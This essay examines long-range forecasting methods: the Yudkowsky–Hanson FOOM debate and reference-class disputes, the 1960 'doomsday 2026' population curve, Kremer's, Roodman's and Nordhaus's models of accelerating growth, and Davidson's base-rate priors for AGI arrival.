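### When the causes change

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) also distinguished three forecasting situations. Engineers who understand every part precisely, as with the first moon rocket, can calculate a result nobody has seen before. The outside view does better where many similar cases exist and people tend to be too optimistic. For something truly new, with no similar cases to draw on, he thought both methods fail. The best anyone can do then is use what he called the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions where the support strongly favors one side.

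Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and its pace presumably depends partly on how fast they think. In 2008 he would not have bet against anyone who extended the curve to 2015, because the same kind of engineers would still be doing the work. But the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it well past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. By then machines could be designing the chips, instead of the human engineers whose work produced the trend.

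If those machines thought a million times faster than people, Yudkowsky said, progress should speed up, and he would be "downright indignant" if it didn't. He would not say by how much, or even whether the curve would stay exponential. In the discussion he pointed out how odd it would be if progress didn't speed up. At one doubling every 18 months, chips would become about 100 times faster in ten years, while the machine engineers would have done ten million years' worth of thinking.

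One commenter thought this was less one-sided than it looked. Engineers already used computers to design chips, he said, and each generation needed more help from computers than the last just to keep the doubling time steady, because the easy improvements were gone. He added that people who had trusted the curve had done well, while several who had bet on faster or slower progress had done badly.

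We can test this objection with some invented numbers. Suppose a doubling now takes two years, the next one requires the same amount of thinking, and each one after that requires twice as much as the one before. Engineers who think a million times faster would still get through 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, in about two years. The pace would fall back to today's only after that. So Yudkowsky would still be right that progress speeds up, even if problems get harder very quickly, provided that thinking is the bottleneck. If most of the two years goes into building factories and running tests, faster thought helps much less. His argument therefore depends on how much of the time goes into thinking, which he didn't estimate.

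Another commenter complained that a prediction with no date cannot be refuted. Someone who predicts that people will upload their minds to computers can say in 2060, if no one has, that it just hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky agreed that this was an obvious problem, but said he couldn't just make up numbers. He asked whether he should pretend to know when AI would start improving itself if he didn't.

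A forecaster who doesn't know the date can still spread the probability over many years. One reader suggested imagining a million valuable tokens to distribute over the next century, where the forecaster keeps only those placed on the year some milestone arrives. Yudkowsky's position was at least partly testable, since a FOOM that took twenty years would contradict him. Much later, he put a probability on a dated outcome, an AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad.

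He also asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials simply didn't continue. Hanson gave a probability of about 1/4 to 1/2 that it would not continue "roughly as it has", and said that this would be only one or two bits of surprise. (An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a half gives one bit and a quarter gives two.)

The published versions of his forecast omit this probability. It leaves a 50% to 75% chance that the next mode will resemble the earlier ones, which is much less confident than "a remarkably precise estimate" suggests. But the forecast still has no deadline, and "roughly" could cover a wide range of outcomes.

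### Hanson's defence

Hanson denied ever meaning that outside views should overrule inside ones. He thought outside views deserved as much attention as inside views and that people neglected them. In the comments under *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he agreed that the two lie on a continuum. In his account, forecasters at the outside end use concepts that sit close to the surface of events and that many people have found useful, while those at the inside end use concepts about internal workings and longer chains of inference. He thought both kinds of forecast depend on how well grounded their concepts are, so he wanted Yudkowsky to examine how earlier writers had fared when they forecast with ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

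Hanson also saw no point beyond which comparison becomes useless. He argued that two things need only share some useful abstraction to be compared, and that social scientists have many abstractions that do not depend on detailed causes.

Hanson also disputed that the causes of growth would change as much as Yudkowsky claimed. He regarded self-improvement as part of the old system, because civilisation has always improved its own means of improvement. Yudkowsky replied that farming fed more inventors and science gave them better methods, but neither changed the human brain. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms, he argued, changes the mind that does the inventing. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what has limited progress. If the main limit has been the brain's fixed design, all past growth rates were recorded under that limit. If the main limits are capital, trade and accumulated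 know-how, changing the design of one mind makes less difference.

Judging concepts by their track record is sensible, but Hanson's growth modes do poorly by that standard. No one had used them to make a successful forecast, and a farmer who applied the same method would have dated the industrial era more than a thousand years too late. Ordinary economics, which Hanson also used, does better because it has been tested many times.

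### Reference class tennis

People had complained about the choice of reference class before. In the 2005 mailing-list discussion of Hanson's question about technical change, one participant wrote that anyone who already has an answer in mind will be biased in choosing a class. The participant asked why one shouldn't use the class of predictions made by people whose names end in N.

Yudkowsky was already calling this "reference class tennis" in 2010, and the case of self-improving AI shows why:

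- Hanson put it with farming and industry, and expected the whole economy to accelerate.
- A Less Wrong contributor called taw put it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%, and expected nothing.
- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the step from evolution to human design. People who expected things to carry on much as before would have looked absurdly cautious at both.

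Whatever happens, somebody can say afterwards that it resembled their class all along. Yudkowsky preferred not to play.

Two of these classes don't conflict. Hanson counted transitions, whether or not anyone predicted them, while taw counted people who predicted one. Both records could be accurate, because no one appears to have predicted farming or industry. If so, the failed prophecies give us reason to distrust anyone who announces a transition, but they are weak evidence about how often transitions occur.

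In a related exchange on Less Wrong that bears more directly on technology, Yudkowsky said that people rarely forecast 20 years ahead by picking a convenient reference class and stopping there. A commenter offered economic growth as a counterexample. At various times people feared that coal, food or oil would run out and that growth would stop. According to the commenter, anyone who ignored the details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted growth of 2–3% a year.

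Yudkowsky suspected that the commenter had picked favourable examples, and offered his own: powered flight, nuclear weapons, the moon landing, computers and the internet. He asked what someone using the outside view would have predicted about those. In his experience, people who appealed to it usually meant that something had never happened and so never would. He thought Ted Nelson and Eric Drexler had made better predictions about the internet, and Leo Szilard about nuclear weapons, by thinking about causes, although they should have been less certain.

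The commenter replied that none of these inventions had been big enough to matter. He said that flight had not raised the trend of economic growth and that nuclear weapons had not changed international relations much. Another reader objected strongly to the claim about nuclear weapons, since the great powers had stopped fighting total wars. The commenter's outside view was that unprecedented events could happen but would not change the fundamentals, so he doubted that AI or uploaded minds would do so.

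The defence works for total output but not for particular inventions. If the economy grows at about 3% a year with or without aeroplanes, a forecaster in 1900 could have predicted its size in 1920 quite well without knowing whether people would fly. The less total output depends on which inventions arrive, the less a forecast of it helps predict them.

Even for the total, the commenter's reference class is weaker evidence than he thought. He chose 20-year periods since 1800, which leaves out the move to farming and the beginning of the move to industry. Hanson looked at a longer period and concluded that a large acceleration was due. Both took an outside view of economic growth, and their answers differed largely because they chose different starting dates.

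### Scoring the side questions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 Less Wrong post, assesses which of the two predicted better. It covers about 700 pages of the debate, including the 2008 posts, a live debate in 2011 and later essays. Because FOOM itself remained untested, the reviewer scored other claims the two had made on which strong evidence had since come in. For each one, the reviewer asked whether events would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky. Counting bits of evidence rests on the same idea, but the reviewer could not calculate bits without stated probabilities. Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

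Yudkowsky easily won the dispute over Cyc, a project begun by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to build AI by entering facts about the world by hand. Hanson thought Cyc was promising because of a lesson Lenat had drawn from his earlier program Eurisko, that AI learns slowly mainly because it knows so little. That is one expert's reading of one project, so it hardly counts as a reference class. Yudkowsky argued from a causal story about knowledge. He said that replacing all of Cyc's English names with random symbols would show that it understands almost nothing about the world. Hanson replied that people couldn't converse either if someone replaced all their words.

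By 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. He had also predicted that AI able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing, but the reverse happened with language models. As of 2026, the leading systems still learn from text, not from Cyc. Yudkowsky's conclusion held up better than his reasoning, because a language model also receives words as arbitrary numbers, yet it learns a great deal from how those numbers occur together.

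Hanson came closer to an outside view when he predicted that brain emulation would arrive before AI. In 2008 he projected trends and estimated that emulating a human brain would take two to six decades. He also noted that most older AI researchers thought success by direct programming was many decades away, so he guessed that emulation would come first. Yudkowsky expected AI to come first but said that nobody knew in which decade. The reviewer gave Yudkowsky only slight credit for this because both men had been so uncertain.

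AI has since moved further ahead of brain emulation. By 2026 AI systems could do skilled work in many fields, and nobody had emulated a human brain. The period in which Hanson expected emulation doesn't begin until 2028, but emulation now looks very unlikely to come first.

**Sharing between AI systems.** Whether a FOOM could stay local depends partly on how easily one AI can use what another has learned. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard. In 2008 every research group had its own design, and he argued that even two AIs with the same design would form their concepts separately, so their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts in a great variety of forms and then settles on a few. His examples included steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail. New technologies are a proper reference class, even though he did not count its members,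 and he used it to predict that AI designs would become standard and sharing would become easier.

The reviewer called Hanson the clear winner. Nearly everyone had settled on neural networks, and mostly on one type, the transformer. Developers routinely built new systems on networks that others had trained. They could sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned.

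Several people who commented on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disagreed. One said that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed almost impossible. Another said that developers mostly threw old models away and trained new ones from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Others pointed out that averaging also works for language models, but only if they share a starting point and early training. Yudkowsky had allowed that systems built on one design by the same programmers might share content with a fair amount of work. He was therefore roughly right about copying the insides of independently trained models, but wrong about how varied designs would be.

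Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky seems to have considered training one model on another's output, which has since become common. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length, along with versions of other companies' smaller open models that it had trained on R1's output. This strengthens Hanson's conclusion that knowledge would spread, but it doesn't show that AI systems can read each other's thoughts.

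**Spreading improvements.** The reviewer separately scored predictions about whether an advance in one AI project would help others. Yudkowsky had expected improvements to stay within the project that made them because designs were incompatible, although in 2011 he conceded that chess programs had gained from shared techniques. Hanson expected improvements to spread, again by analogy with other industries. The reviewer judged him entirely correct, since a better transformer helps with speech, images and language. R1 supports this, as it came only about four months after OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model. One commenter thought the reviewer had misunderstood Yudkowsky's claim, which was about an AI that modifies its own code. On this view, human researchers copying one another doesn't test the claim. By 2026, AI systems had taken over part of the research work at some companies,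 so a fairer test may become possible.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much AI progress depends on better algorithms rather than more computing power. Yudkowsky argued from evolution that because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson relied on older AI researchers, who said that successes in their field come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously". His reference class of past successes was loosely defined, and he combined it with a simple explanation of what caused them.

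The reviewer sided with Hanson. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet succeeded largely because its developers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much bigger network. The computing power used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020.

Commenters questioned how much this proves. One imagined sending either modern chips or the paper that introduced the transformer back to 2008, and thought researchers would have got a long way with the paper and 2008 hardware. Another recalled estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that algorithms were improving faster than computing power was growing. A third noted that a trained language model could run on a laptop. The reviewer replied that such small models were much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning.

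Yudkowsky's claim about the desktop concerns what is possible in principle, so the existence of large data centres cannot refute it. But his expectation about what would drive progress has matched events poorly. Developers found better algorithms in 2025 and 2026, but they also used far more computing power than before, and nobody reached the frontier with a desktop.

### What the score leaves out

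The result depends heavily on which claims are included. Yudkowsky has said that events went further in his direction than he had argued, because systems such as GPT-3 had simpler designs and more general abilities than Hanson's view allowed. He remembered telling Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". The reviewer searched the text for "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find the remark.

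But Hanson had also dismissed the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture as "pure fantasy". The reviewer did not score that statement, and it looks much worse now than it did then. One commenter thought Hanson's view ruled out deep learning altogether, because Hanson expected AI to need a lot of custom engineering for each skill.

The reviewer declined to say who was right about whether AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated. Hanson thought it did, and Yudkowsky thought AI with the right architecture could do without much of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as evidence for his view. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. GPT-4, a much more general system, learned from a vast amount of human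 writing. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 learn partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but they generally start from models trained on human text, so each side can still cite part of the evidence.

The reviewer concluded that forecasters should not rely heavily on concepts that have yet to produce good predictions. Five scored claims are weak evidence for that advice, especially since the two about sharing are likely to be either both right or both wrong. Hanson's successful predictions drew on how technologies usually standardise and how earlier AI projects had succeeded. Both reference classes are much closer to the question than economic growth since two million BC, the basis for his growth modes, which produced none of the five predictions.

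The central disagreement is still open. By October 2026, no AI project had left all its rivals behind within weeks, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had set a deadline for this. Hanson's 1% forecast would score only about 0.14 bits better than a 10% forecast if it never happens, and at least 3.3 bits worse if it does.

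## Accelerating growth curves: the 2026 "doomsday" date and Nordhaus's tests

In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They wrote that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Most forecasts drawn from long-run growth don't specify a date.

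### The fit and the failure

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. A whole population may then act like one player in a game against nature, and more members may make it a better player. So they let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, $N$:

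$$\frac{dN}{dt}=a_0N^{1+1/k},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N=\frac{K}{(t_0-t)^{k}}.$$

This is hyperbolic growth. Its rate rises with the size of the quantity, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, here $t_0$, which an ordinary exponential never does. Their best fit was

$$N=\frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}},$$

with a typical error of about 7%. They put a margin of 5.5 years on the date, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was presumably a joke. With $k$ so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling should have taken about 34 years and the one after that 17.

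The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The formula gives a world population of about 62 trillion for 12 November 2026, or one person for every two square metres of land. The actual population a few weeks before that date was about 8.3 billion.

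The forecast looked good for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, who followed the argument for decades, published a note in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Accounts differ on when population fell behind the forecast. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts it around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead of the curve at the halfway point in 1994. Comparing the formula with current estimates year by year puts the change in 1994 or 1995.

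The growth rate fell below the curve much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and was down to about 1.8% by 1980, when the formula required 2.1%. By 1994 the formula required 3%. Population stayed above the curve through the 1980s only because it had grown so fast in the 1950s and 1960s. Anyone checking population size would have noticed the failure about fifteen years later than someone checking its growth rate.

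The cause was a fall in fertility. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population had soared because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because couples chose to have more. Once more children survived, couples had fewer, especially as contraception and city life spread. The UN now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

The data alone probably could not have shown this in 1960, because population was then slightly ahead of the curve, and a forecaster who trusted recent figures would have moved doomsday closer. Von Foerster and colleagues thought their forecast was safe because it extended two thousand years of data by only 4%. That is true in years, but on their curve population doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and then infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

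They also offered a sort of backtest. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while the margin in 1960 was about 10. Most of this improvement comes from being nearer the date, since 300 years is about a quarter of the time Charlemagne had left until 2026, and 10 years is about a seventh of the time left in 1960. They also measured every error against their own predicted date, so the exercise could only show that older data gave similar curves.

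A different reference class would have helped more. In one European country after another, death rates had fallen first and birth rates some decades later. A forecaster who treated each country as a separate case, instead of fitting one curve to the whole world, would have had good reason to expect the same elsewhere. But choosing that class means treating births and deaths separately, which already takes some knowledge of the mechanism. Von Foerster and colleagues started with separate terms for fertility and mortality, then lost the information that mattered by merging them into a single rate.

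Their defenders can say that the forecast only described what would happen if past growth continued. The paper even proposed avoiding doomsday by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the rate has since fallen slightly below half. But read that way, the claim could never have failed. A curve of this type is also easy to adjust after its forecast fails. *End of the world in 2026?* invites readers to refit the formula themselves, and suggests that moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising $k$ to 1.17 also gives a reasonably good fit.

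### Why growth that feeds on itself reaches infinity

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the hyperbola and applied it to population figures going back a million years. His argument needs only two assumptions. The first is Malthusian and also underlies DeLong's estimates: income per person stays near subsistence. With a fixed amount of land, output is $Y=AN^{\alpha}$, where $A$ is technology, $N$ is population and $\alpha$ is less than 1. If $Y/N$ always returns to the same level, then $A$ must be proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, so the growth of technology limits how fast population can grow.

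The second assumption is that everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and that everyone else can then use it. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so technology's growth rate is $cN$ for some constant $c$. Putting the two together gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt}=\frac{c}{1-\alpha}\,N,$$

which is the 1960 equation with $k=1$.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. The Old World was indeed the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia, and then Tasmania. There are very few cases, and Kremer knew the result beforehand, but the comparison checks the mechanism in a way that the world total cannot.

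The derivation also shows when the curve should stop working. Once people no longer have more children as they get richer, the first assumption fails and population no longer follows technology. Kremer, writing 25 years after population growth had peaked, allowed for this change. Von Foerster and colleagues had a similar equation but no account of why people have children, so they could not have foreseen this limit.

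### Roodman's random shocks

In a 2020 essay for the funder Open Philanthropy, David Roodman applied the argument to world product instead of population. He thought output was a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate, and output growth hadn't slowed as much as population growth.

The essay shows that explosive growth follows easily from textbook economics. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 in the next generation, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36. The usual growth models avoid this by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed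 rates, however rich the economy becomes.

Roodman's forecast used a simpler model, $dy/dt=s\,y^{1+B}$, whose only variable is world product $y$. If $B=0$, growth is exponential. If $B$ is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. He estimated $B$ at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. After a doubling that took 20 years, all the remaining doublings together would take another 43 years.

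He added random shocks to this equation to account for events such as plagues and wars, which a smooth curve ignores. He hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible instead of inevitable, but they didn't. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side, and a 1 in $10^{69}$ chance that this never happens. That chance is calculated assuming the model is correct, so it shouldn't be used as a probability about the actual world.

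Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given year and checking where the next observation fell among its simulated futures. If the model were right, the 14 resulting percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern over time. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. If the model were right, the chance of three given observations all being that high would be one in a thousand. The four observations since 1990 were all low. As Roodman acknowledged, the model predicted too little growth during the industrial revolution and too much in the past few decades.

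World product has continued to fall short of his curve since then. The smooth version of the curve passes through $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. It implies that world product should have grown by about 54% between 2019 and 2025, but actual growth was roughly a fifth. The pandemic explains some of the gap, and random shocks can produce a few slow years, so this doesn't refute a median of 2047. But the curve requires faster growth every year, and if growth stays near 3%, the shortfall will soon be hard to blame on chance.

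A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion, suggested that the values are low because acceleration seems to come in runs, so a slow period makes further slow years more likely. Roodman's model leaves this out to keep the mathematics simple, and the commenter guessed that including it would delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years.

Roodman takes the infinite output his model projects for 2047 as a sign that the model stops being accurate before then, because some neglected factor begins to matter. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up to his model with several inputs and no random shocks, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the long-run path is unstable and that output "might someday spike or plunge or follow a complicated path". He names AI as the most plausible route to another explosion.

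This reading is sensible, but it removes most of what made the original forecast testable. Either a boom or a crash would fit it, and because it sets no date, only a very long stretch of steady growth would count against it.

### Doubts about the early data, and the case for steady growth

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, doubted that the historical record supports a hyperbola. The figures for early populations are largely guesses. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones, whose estimates historians use widely, defending their numbers: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Such guesses are worse than ordinary noise because a scholar who has two rough estimates a thousand years apart will usually join them with a smooth line, and anyone who fits a curve to the data will then find a smooth trend.

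Garfinkel also argued that Kremer's main regressions show only that population growth had increased, which everyone knew. For example, if an economy grew at 0.1% a year until 1750 and 3% a year ever after, a regression would find a positive relation between its size and its growth rate. But the larger size would not be causing the faster growth, and growth would stay at 3%.

Garfinkel's own best guess was that growth before modern times was messy, with a rough ceiling in each era. He also collected radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming sped up growth separately in different regions.

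Roodman replied that Garfinkel had given Kremer too little credit, because Kremer had checked whether his errors looked random. A curve of the wrong shape leaves errors that come in runs, first too high and then too low. This is a good defence of Kremer, but Roodman's own model fails the same check, and he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He added that episodes would not remove the infinity. If growth comes in distinct steps, as Hanson proposed, and each step is a hundred times faster than the last and lasts a similar number of doublings, the steps still all fit before a finite date.

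The better argument for steady growth comes from the past century. Income per person in the industrial countries has grown at a fairly stable rate, even though their economies became many times larger and could pay for far more research. If growth were still strongly self-reinforcing, it should have accelerated. Those economies also resemble today's world economy more than Bronze Age farming societies do, and the data are much better. But a forecaster who used only the years between two accelerations would never predict an acceleration.

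In 2021 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, asked what to believe if neither account is secure, and whether explosive growth, which he defined as at least 30% a year, might happen this century. He argued, in part, that economists understand so little about what sets the long-run growth rate that nobody can confidently rule it out. He also argued that more output once led to more people and more ideas, until falling fertility broke this loop, and that AI that can do people's work might restore it, since extra output could then pay for extra machine workers.

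The argument from ignorance is easy to put into numbers. Suppose someone gives an 80% weight to the steady account, with a 1% chance of explosive growth by 2100, and 20% to the self-reinforcing account, with a 50% chance. The total is

$$0.8\times0.01+0.2\times0.5\approx 0.11.$$

Almost all of that 11% comes from the view this person thinks is probably wrong. To get well below it, they would have to be surer of the steady account than the evidence justifies. Davidson's version has a threshold and a deadline, so it can be scored in principle. But the 20% weight is a judgment, and the same ignorance means growth could also stagnate.

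Roodman made a stronger version of the point, that giving his model even a tiny weight makes the expected value of future output infinite, but I think this version proves less.

 Any weight above zero gives that same answer, so it cannot help anyone decide how large the weight should be.

### Nordhaus's signs of an approaching takeoff

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist Nordhaus started from a theory of growth instead of a long historical series. He asked what signs an economy should show before a takeoff, then checked American data for them. He defined a singularity, for practical purposes, as growth above 20% a year.

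Computing has become cheaper very quickly, but that alone need not speed up economic growth, because people also need food, energy and other things that computers don't supply. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace everything else (the elasticity of substitution between them).

Nordhaus first tested whether consumer spending could accelerate growth. If consumers respond to falling prices by spending a larger share of their income on the goods that improve fastest, those goods come to dominate spending and average growth rises. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, he found a slight shift away from those goods, which lowered growth by around 0.1% a year. Even strong substitution by consumers could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest sector.

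Production can go further, because firms can use information capital to make more of it. In his model, output depends on labour $L$ and on capital $K$ multiplied by its technology $A$. Growth is then

$$g_Y=\theta\,(g_A+g_K)+(1-\theta)\,g_L,$$

where $\theta$ measures how strongly output responds to capital. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, $\theta$ shrinks towards zero, and slow-growing labour holds everything back. If the elasticity is exactly 1, $\theta$ stays constant and growth settles down. If it is above 1, $\theta$ approaches 1 and output becomes proportional to $AK$. With technology improving at a constant rate $h$ and a share $s$ of output saved, growth becomes

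$$g_Y\approx h+s\,\frac{Y}{K}.$$

Because $Y/K$ then rises at the rate $h$, growth keeps accelerating even though technology improves no faster than before. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Capital takes nearly all the income, but wages still soar because total output grows so fast.

He drew six tests from this model.

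| Sign to look for | Why the theory predicts it | American data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Otherwise labour limits growth | Near 1; estimates for 1948–2014 run from 0.66 to 1.12 | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | Output accelerates while labour does not | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | $\theta$ approaches 1 | Up since 1990, and faster since 2000 | Positive |
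| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Effective capital piles up faster than output | Fell slowly from 1960 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information as a rising share of capital | Firms shift to the capital that improves fastest | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Faster productivity growth outside computing | Unmeasured improvements in computers would appear in the industries that use them | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

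Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to estimate when the takeoff would happen. Growth in his simulation passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the recent pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity is not near.

The rising capital share is weaker support than the table suggests. With a constant elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, the model implies

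$$\theta=a\left(\frac{AK}{Y}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

for some constant $a$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, capital's share can rise only when effective capital rises relative to output. In the American data, capital's share rose after 2000 while the quality-adjusted ratio of capital to output edged down. Unless the statistics badly understate how much capital has improved, something outside the model raised the share. Nordhaus himself mentions housing and measurement errors as possible causes.

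More recent figures do little to change the verdicts. By late 2025 labour's share of income in American nonfarm business had fallen to about 54%, which leaves about 46% for capital on Nordhaus's definition. At 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take another 72 years to rise the remaining 34 points, so the date is still close to 2100. Output per hour has grown by around 2% a year since 2019, which is faster than in the 2010s but about average for the period since the Second World War, and far short of the acceleration in the model.

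Nordhaus's paper also contains a much shorter-range prediction about hardware. He noted that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 performed 93 million billion operations a second and that speeds had been rising by 82% a year, and wrote that machines would reach a billion billion by 2017. At that rate it would take four years, until 2020. The first machine to pass the mark on the official ranking did so in 2022. Anyone could see that the prediction failed because it had a number and a date, but its failure is not evidence for or against the larger theory.

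Nordhaus's six signs follow from the structure of one model, not from a reference class. He did not collect economies that had taken off and look for what they had in common beforehand, and no economy has ever grown at 20% a year for the reason he describes. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson agreed that the data reject most of the model's predictions, but pointed out that it is far from the only possible model. A forum commenter thought that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-run data and a much more opinionated model than Roodman's.

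Nordhaus uses the theory to derive claims that can fail within years instead of centuries, and several did. A failure counts only against the gradual route to a takeoff, however, because his model assumes a fixed elasticity and steadily improving technology, so capital's share climbs for decades before growth explodes. He admits that the elasticity has no reason to stay constant, and AI that could replace most workers would change it. Someone who expected such AI in 2040 would have predicted much the same productivity figures for 2014 as someone who never expected it, so those figures don't favor either view.

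## Arrival dates from base rates: Davidson's priors for general AI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated how likely AI that could replace most workers is to arrive by a given year, while ignoring almost everything about how AI works. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Since then, this person has heard only how many researchers and how much computing power the field uses, and that it has not yet built such AI.

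Success here means developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He mainly asks how likely this is by the end of 2036. His answer is a prior, a probability to hold before looking at more specific evidence.

### Laplace's rule and the first ten years

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of $N$ days. He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that at first every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $N$ sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then $(N+1)/(N+2)$, a result called Laplace's rule of succession.

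To apply it to AGI, we can treat each year of research as a trial that might succeed. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of another failure in 2021 is 65/66. The chance of failing every year until 2036 is

$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{65}{81}\approx 0.80,$$

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by then.

But the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the very first year of research and 91% within ten years. Anyone in 1956 who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have given much lower figures. The results also depend on how long each trial lasts. With one trial a month, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%, and with one trial every two years it falls to 83%.

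### A lower starting chance

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, $p$. If the first $n$ years fail, next year's chance is

$$\frac{1}{1/p+n}.$$

Multiplying the chances of failure for the following $m$ years, as before, makes nearly all the terms cancel:

$$P(\text{no success in } m \text{ years})=\frac{1/p+n-1}{1/p+n+m-1}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case $p=1/2$, but Davidson prefers $p=1/300$. With that value, $n=64$ and $m=16$, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is $363/379$, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI is about 4%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $p$ and also shows the chance of AGI in the first 16 years of research under each value.

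| $p$ | Chance in the first 16 years | Chance in 2021 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

With $p=1/300$, 64 years of failure lower the chance of AGI in a 16-year period only from 5.1% to 4.2%, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries should not be very surprised that it didn't arrive within decades. Davidson concluded that the field's long record of failure is a weak reason to think AGI is far off. Anyone who wants a figure well below 5% must have thought from the start that AGI would be extremely hard.

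Another setting controls how fast the forecaster learns from failure. Letting each failure count double, which Davidson also found reasonable, lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%, a much smaller effect than changing $p$ has.

### Four reference classes for one number

To choose $p$, Davidson used four reference classes.

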